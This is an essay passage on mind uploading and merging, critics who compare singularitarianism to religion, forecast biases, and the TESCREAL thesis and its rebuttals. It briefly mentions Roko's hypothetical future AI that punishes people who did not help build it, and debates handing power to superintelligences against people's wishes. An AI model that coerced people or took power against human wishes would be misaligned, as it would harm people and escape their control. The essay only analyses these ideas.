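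People who hope to be reconstructed depend even more on others, because they will be dead when somebody decides whether to do it. Chalmers considered leaving a bank account to pay for his reconstruction, but doubted that money would still mean much after an intelligence explosion. He joked that his own strategy is to write about uploading, so that our successors will reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong".

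### Uploading and merging compared

Uploading makes copying a problem from the start. The file that holds a woman's mind can run on two computers at once, so copies of her may compete for her name, savings and marriage, and a thief could steal her whole mind. Merging with a machine avoids this as long as her living brain holds something essential that nobody can duplicate. Once the brain dies, whatever remains is software, which has the same risks as an upload and can be backed up in the same way.

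Merging with AI preserves continuity better than uploading, since a person can stay awake, keep her body and never have to ask whether she is the same person who went into the scanner. But adding AI does not replace her existing neurons, so her brain's death could still be a sudden break unless the artificial part had taken over her memories and character by then. Cell-by-cell replacement would avoid the breaks at both scanning and brain death, but it needs tools even further off than a scanner.

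Uploading protects her better than merging does from a gradual loss of self. A faithful emulation starts with her whole mind as it was when scanned, and she could then refuse all upgrades. Merging changes her from the start, because it is meant to give her abilities she lacks. If each upgrade keeps 99 per cent of her character and attachments, 100 upgrades leave about 37 per cent and 500 leave less than 1 per cent. She might approve of every upgrade, as Schneider's customer does.

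Uploading and merging both make a person dependent on other people. An upload can't exist even briefly without a working computer, though she might own it and keep spare copies with several hosts. A lightly merged person can still think with her own brain if she loses her connection. A heavily merged person needs the company's machines to think and a mortal body to stay alive.

Someone who holds the brain view should want neither uploading nor a merger as a way to outlive her body, and should put her money into research on ageing. Someone who can't decide between the theories has a reason to prefer uploading as a last resort. If she waits until her body is failing to have a destructive scan, she loses at most a few weeks of life if the brain view is true, and may gain centuries if it is false. A merger would put more of her life at risk, because she has to begin while her brain is healthy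 enough to pass on what it holds.

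## Critics who call it a religion or an ideology

Critics compare singularitarianism to a religion mainly because of its hope of outliving the body. Many adherents expect a sudden break in history, an end to death and the arrival of enormously powerful minds, and for years only a small group claimed to know that any of this was coming. More recent critics describe the movement as part of an ideology that drives the AI industry.

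### Raptures and apocalypses

The best-known comparison comes from *The Cassini Division* (1998), a novel in which the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Shalizi's review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, quotes the phrase. Many evangelical Christians believe that at the Rapture, Jesus will carry believers up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The extropians made similar jokes about themselves. According to Red Herring (1999), a business magazine, they called the strange world they expected by the 2030s "the technorapture". When Hanson (2000) read the novel, he told the extropians' mailing list that "people like us are clearly the bad guys". But the nerds in the book do get their Rapture. MacLeod was mocking the kind of people who want a singularity, and his mockery is no evidence that they are mistaken about it.

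In "The Consciousness Conundrum", an essay for IEEE Spectrum's 2008 issue on the singularity, the science journalist John Horgan called the idea "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and told engineers to work on poverty, disease and other present problems instead. His scientific argument was that neuroscientists don't know how the brain's signals encode thoughts, so nobody can copy a mind into a computer. This is still a serious objection to uploading, but it is much weaker against superintelligence, because engineers have since built very capable AI without learning how the brain encodes thoughts.

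*Waiting for the Rapture*, IEEE Spectrum's introduction to its 2008 issue on the singularity, explained that most of the invited authors were not on record as embracing or rejecting "singularity dogma". Most agreed that a computer could in principle match the brain, but expected this to take centuries. That estimate looks much less likely to be right now than it did in 2008.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes a more detailed comparison in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He uses "Apocalyptic AI" for a group of popular-science books, especially those by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, and compares them with ancient apocalypses such as the Book of Revelation. The table sets his comparison beside the views in Yudkowsky's *Principles*.

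| | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky's *Principles* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil forces make good people suffer | The body limits the mind and then dies | People die every day, and every mind is merely human |
| What ends it | God, by a fixed plan | Evolution and technology, inevitably | People who build a greater mind, and who may fail |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Robots at first, then software | Uploading is one possibility |
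| New world | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace, spreading across the universe | Anything from an end to poverty to endless growth, or extinction |
| The dead | They rise again | Computers simulate them | Not part of the definition |

The comparison fits Moravec and Kurzweil much better than it fits Yudkowsky. In the ancient texts, God has already decided how history will end, and Moravec and Kurzweil give evolution much the same role. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on what people did.

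The sociologist James Hughes found a different religious pattern in Yudkowsky's project. In a 2008 essay on millennialism, the expectation of a coming perfect age, he warned that such thinking tends to go wrong through excessive optimism or pessimism, through passivity, or through the belief that a chosen few will save everyone. He considered the Singularity Institute messianic because a small, almost monastic group hoped to protect humanity by building a benevolent machine with godlike powers. This fairly describes the institute's early plan, in which a couple of dozen people would have settled everyone's future. It fits the later campaign for a treaty less well, since a treaty needs governments' support.

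Geraci believes that Western authors absorb apocalyptic ideas from their culture, even though nearly all of them reject God. To show that other stories about robots are possible, he describes Japan, where Shinto finds spiritual power in manufactured objects as well as natural ones. When Japanese companies first brought robots into their factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for the machines. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, though he also said nobody can be sure that a robot will ever be conscious. The contrast makes it plausible that religion affects what people hope for from machines. But Japan differs from the United States in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of Kurzweil's outlook comes from Christianity and how much from his graphs.

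### Whether transhumanism is a religion

Whether transhumanism is a religion depends mostly on the definition of religion. Geraci borrows the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This definition includes transhumanism, but arguably also includes debate about the moral status of animals. Horváth and Lovász, in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, follow the psychologist William James and define religion as experiences that shape a person's identity, such as a feeling of transcendence. A narrower definition that requires worship or a god would exclude most transhumanists.

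Sherbert's *Transhumanism* (2024) argues that the movement is a survival of Christian ideology in secular and scientific form. The anthropologist Abou Farman, as summarised in CASTAC's *After, and Before, Anthropos*, argues instead that transhumanism became possible once religion lost its monopoly on answering ultimate questions. If the Church can't speak with authority about eternity, perhaps futurists can. On Farman's account, transhumanists and Christians may resemble each other because they are answering the same question, even if neither copied the other.

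Surveys of the World Transhumanist Association, which Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded in 1998, give some idea of what ordinary transhumanists believe. Most members described themselves as secular, but a sizeable minority were religious or spiritual. Only a minority expected a singularity by 2050, so critics who treat the singularity as an article of faith for all transhumanists are wrong about most of these members. But these members chose to join and to answer the surveys, and people who only read Kurzweil's books may think differently.

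Geraci surveyed robotics enthusiasts, recruited through robots.net and elsewhere, and found that 30 per cent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. This shows that the ideas circulated widely among hobbyists, but not how many of those readers believed them. People who like such books may also have been more willing to take part. When Geraci visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these claims.

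Religious transhumanists complicate the argument further, because they don't consider the comparison to religion an insult. The neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín calls transhumanism a false religion and a death cult, and in *The false religion of transhumanism* accuses it of promoting humanity's self-destruction for the benefit of a posthuman race. Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, answered that critics have called every large religion a death cult. In *A False Account of Transhumanism* (2024), he finds it ironic that the charge often comes from people who themselves hope for an immaterial heaven.

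### What the resemblance shows

Yudkowsky's Ultratechnology principle required the singularity to be a natural event, and singularitarians have since listed other differences from the Rapture. They say that people would cause the event, that its outcome is uncertain, that nobody gets special treatment for having believed, and that unbelievers face no punishment. An exception to the last point appeared in 2010, when a LessWrong user named Roko imagined a future AI that would punish people who had known it might exist and had not helped to create it. His argument shows that someone can come up with a version of hell without believing in anything supernatural, though few people on the site accepted it and Yudkowsky deleted the post.

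A claim can also resemble a religious one and still be true. In The New Atlantis, a journal that is often critical of transhumanism, one writer recalled people who considered environmentalism a "secular religion" and thought it deeply problematic for that reason alone. Environmentalists do warn of a coming catastrophe and ask people to change how they live. But scientists measure temperatures to find out whether the climate is warming, and the results don't depend on the psychology of environmentalists. In the case of nuclear weapons, a small group of experts really did know of a power that could end civilisation.

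The comparison is stronger as an argument about track records. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so a new prediction of this kind deserves suspicion. How much depends on which earlier predictions are similar enough to count. Unlike a preacher's calculation of a date from scripture, Good's argument has a mechanism that people can inspect, and researchers can measure whether AI is speeding up AI research. The movement's own missed dates are a fairer basis for distrust than the failures of unrelated prophets.

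*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own attacks on "millenarianism" to Christian and political arguments about determinism from the first half of the twentieth century. Even if that history is right, it doesn't refute the critics, and Christian roots don't refute Kurzweil either.

People on every side of the AI debate now accuse their opponents of following a religion. After a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's gate in April 2026, the investor Marc Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", by which he meant people like Yudkowsky. Andreessen favours rapid AI development, and critics say he belongs to the same supposed religion.

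### Whether fear of death biases forecasts

A testable version of the religious criticism is that people who fear death want the singularity to arrive in time to save them, and that this wish distorts their forecasts of when it will arrive. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected public forecasts of when people would be able to move their minds into computers. She compared each date with the year in which the forecaster would turn 70, and found that they matched. The writer Kevin Kelly later turned this into the "Maes–Garreau law", according to which people tend to forecast a favourite technology for the latest date that still falls within their own lifetimes.

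Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea on a larger collection in their 2012 paper "How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To". The Singularity Institute had gathered 257 statements about the future of AI going back to 1950, and 95 of them gave a usable date for human-level AI. Where Armstrong and Sotala could find a forecaster's age, they compared the time until the predicted date with the forecaster's remaining life expectancy. The dates did not cluster just before the forecasters' expected deaths, as they should have if the law held.

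More than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were made in, and experts were no less likely to do this than anyone else. If fear of death set the dates, a 30-year-old who expected to live to 80 would predict AI in nearly 50 years, and a 75-year-old with the same expectation would predict it in nearly five. If both simply said 20 years, the younger would expect AI at 50 and the older would expect to die before it arrived. Forecasters may favor 20 years because it is soon enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to check the forecast soon.

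Kurzweil fits the suspicion quite well. He was born in 1948 and will be 97 in his forecast year of 2045, about the latest age at which he could hope to see a singularity. Yudkowsky doesn't fit it, because as a teenager in 1996 he forecast a singularity for 2021, decades before he could expect to die.

Armstrong and Sotala's result is evidence against a general bias in forecasts of human-level AI, but it does not rule out a narrower one. Maes had asked about moving minds into computers, where the wish to survive should matter most, whereas a scientist who forecasts human-level AI may have no interest in living forever. People may also publish forecasts only when they expect something exciting soon, which would bias the whole collection regardless of the forecasters' ages. Even proof of wishful thinking would only be a reason to ignore the affected dates, and critics would still have to answer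 the argument that a singularity is possible.

### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means Ben Goertzel's vision of people merging with technology and spreading through the universe. Rationalism means the community around LessWrong, which tries to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and longtermists consider improving the distant future a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres published their full argument in 2024. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they wanted to explain how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI.

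Their thesis combines several claims, some much better supported than others. The claim of shared origins is largely right about the first three movements and about rationalism, which Yudkowsky links to them. Effective altruism also has roots elsewhere, especially in Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries should give far more to the poor. Cosmism fits the claim worst, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist.

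The movements overlap in people and money. Bostrom helped to found organised transhumanism in Europe and later supplied longtermists with some of their main arguments, and effective altruists became important donors to Yudkowsky's institute. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and some of its early backers had connections to effective altruism (EA). One of those backers, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company".

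These ties help to explain who founded the leading companies and why they aimed at general intelligence so early, but they don't show what any particular employee believes. Globaia's digest of the paper notes that people associated with one of the ideologies may not hold all the views described, and that many AI workers don't know they are close to these ideologies. Even calling oneself a TESCREAList is weak evidence of belief. Truthdig reports that Andreessen used the word in his Twitter profile for a while, but he may have been mocking the people who coined it.

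### The eugenic inheritance

Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and in the twentieth century governments sterilised many people against their will in the name of eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL movements continue this tradition as a second wave of eugenics based on new technology. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was an outspoken eugenicist. This connection is real but weak, because the modern movement began decades later and most transhumanists oppose state control over reproduction.

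Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* discusses a message Bostrom sent to the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, in which he made a racist claim about intelligence and used a slur. He apologised in January 2023. In *Superintelligence*, he considered raising human intelligence by choosing among embryos. Many people would call this liberal eugenics, since parents rather than governments would make the choice. Critics reply that voluntary choices can still put pressure on parents and treat disabled people's lives as mistakes to avoid.

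That reply is a serious objection to selecting embryos for intelligence, but a singularitarian doesn't have to support the practice. Someone can want a benevolent superintelligence, or hope to upload her mind, and have no opinion about which embryos other people select. The charge of eugenics therefore applies to particular people and proposals within the bundle and cannot settle whether superintelligence is desirable.

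A broader concern is that people who rank minds by intelligence may rank humans the same way. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the bundle depends on early eugenicists' ideas of intelligence and that its promise to liberate all humanity does not really include Black and other marginalised people. Yudkowsky's Globalism principle is that the benefits should be shared with everyone, but it does not show who would make the decisions or who would actually benefit. A few companies, mostly in one part of California, now make many of those decisions.

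### The harm done by pursuing utopia

Gebru and Torres also claim that the pursuit of utopia is harmful now. In an abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they argue that nobody can properly test whether a system meant to do everything is safe. An engineer can test a system with a specific purpose against a specification, such as the load a bridge has to carry, but a system meant to do everything has no such specification. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should not take building it for granted. Yudkowsky reaches a similar practical conclusion from inside the supposed bundle, although he worries about extinction and they worry more about present harms.

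According to TIME, Gebru's institute studies the AI industry's dependence on poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South. Some critics believe that talk of extinction draws attention away from such people. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports their explanation that members of the elite worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to harm them unless it harms everyone. This might explain why some rich people worry about extinction, but it would kill poor people too.

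Survey experiments published by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in 2025 tested part of the distraction claim with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments don't show whether such warnings divert research grants or politicians' time, which are more limited than public concern.

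The pursuit of utopia may also justify too much, as Häggström feared when he read Bostrom's calculations about future lives. *Whose Safety?* argues that fear of apocalypse can likewise encourage people to race, because each wants to build superintelligence before someone worse does. The history of OpenAI and Anthropic gives this claim some support, since both companies began with people who thought AI could be extremely dangerous and that they should be among those building it.

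The attack on Altman's home could be an example of a different kind of harm. The 20-year-old suspect had described himself as an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. Hughes had warned years earlier that beliefs about the fate of humanity could lead to violence. But the suspect's parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness, and AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. One case is also weak evidence about the hundreds of thousands of people who have read the same arguments.

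### Becker's and Torres's criticism

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science writer, makes a related case in *More Everything Forever* (2025), with less emphasis on eugenics. He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that attracts billionaires because it reduces every problem to a technical one, promises endless growth for their companies and offers an escape from all limits, including death. He spends much of the book arguing that the promised futures are physically or biologically implausible, for instance because exponential trends end and Mars is a terrible place to live.

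Becker's criticism is stronger than one that relies on motives because he examines whether the promises are feasible, and a false promise is worthless whoever makes it. His criticism is most convincing on uploading and space settlements, which remain far off, and less convincing on AI, where some capabilities that sceptics considered remote have already arrived. His account of motives explains why a billionaire might like these ideas, but not why a poorly paid researcher or a student would.

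Torres left the evangelical faith of their childhood and embraced transhumanism, which filled what they call "a religion-shaped hole". They later became, in their words, an "ardent apostate". This history gives Torres unusual knowledge of the literature and also a reason to see religion in it. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, reached a similar view and told Religion News Service that this faith is more influential than most of the world's religions.

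In an October 2026 article on whether the singularity could cause a war, Torres considers how the movement would achieve its goals. Some AI safety researchers imagine a good future in which humanity solves the technical problems and then hands power to trustworthy superintelligences. Torres objects that they have hardly considered how the handover would happen if most people opposed it. This is an important practical question even if the machines would be perfectly benevolent. But Torres also writes that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want a superintelligence to take over, and cites no survey. People might answer differently if a pollster mentioned that a superintelligence might cure their illness.

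Torres also calls Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander "pro-extinctionist", although both have spent years trying to prevent human extinction. In an article for *The Nation*, Torres argues that uploaded humans would differ so much from biological ones that they would be a new species of "digital posthumans". If everyone uploaded and the last biological human died, Torres would therefore say that humanity had gone extinct. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan replies that Yudkowsky is one of the most "anti-death" people they have ever met, and that Torres is free to believe an upload of Brennan would not be Brennan.

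Their underlying disagreement is about personal identity. On the psychological view, everyone might upload without anyone dying, while on the brain view they would all be dead. The term "pro-extinctionist" assumes the brain view without acknowledging the dispute. It more fairly describes someone who would accept machines replacing humanity with no person surviving in any form.

### Replies from people under the label

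In one of the earliest replies, published in 2023, James Hughes and the computer scientist Eli Sennesh argued that the TESCREAL thesis resembles a conspiracy theory because it combines philosophies with incompatible principles into a single hidden force. Hughes is a left-wing transhumanist, and socialists such as J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal were writing about redesigned bodies and minds in the 1920s, so he and Sennesh object to treating hopes for radical technology as belonging to the right. They were still making this case in November 2025, when they discussed the acronym's problems and a possible alternative futurism on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?*

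Calling the thesis a "conspiracy theory" goes too far, because Gebru and Torres name real people and organisations, many of whom worked together openly, and their argument doesn't depend on a secret plan. Hughes and Sennesh are right, though, that shared intellectual origins don't give people the same aims. The philosopher Seth Lazar also objects that the thesis is "highly polemical" and ignores many strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. Research on general intelligence is older than extropianism, and companies have an obvious commercial reason to pursue it now.

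In Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the TESCREAL concept can help confused outsiders, who might read Yudkowsky or Andreessen without knowing about the transhumanist background. But Brennan thinks Torres rarely separates the ideas behind a conversation from the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism.

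The biggest difficulty for the thesis is that people under the label are now divided over whether to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt. Effective accelerationists want rapid, unregulated development. They say "let it rip", and wrote on an early website that they had "no affinity for biological humans". Torres calls this a family dispute and a "clash of eschatologies", meaning rival beliefs about how history ends. In Torres's view, the two sides disagree only about timing, since both ultimately want to build a vast civilisation in space.

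If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, however, human survival to 2101 may depend on whether people build superintelligence in 2030 or 2100. The two sides also disagree about what AI is. Brennan points out that Andreessen expects it to transform the world roughly as the internet did, while many AI safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make them immortal.

The split also weakens the claim that TESCREAL beliefs drive the race. If these beliefs lead some people to build superintelligence and others to demand a ban on it, something else must explain the difference. Money, rivalry and different estimates of the danger are obvious candidates. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a critical study of AI executives, accounts for this better by starting from a different belief, that technology is the best answer to every problem. In its account, longtermism can either support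 warnings about existential risk or make AGI seem necessary for humanity's future.

Brennan lives among rationalists and effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area. They have friends who work at Anthropic and know others who consider the company part of the problem. Brennan told Religion News Service that they regularly go to parties where about half the guests think the other half are "driving humanity extinct".
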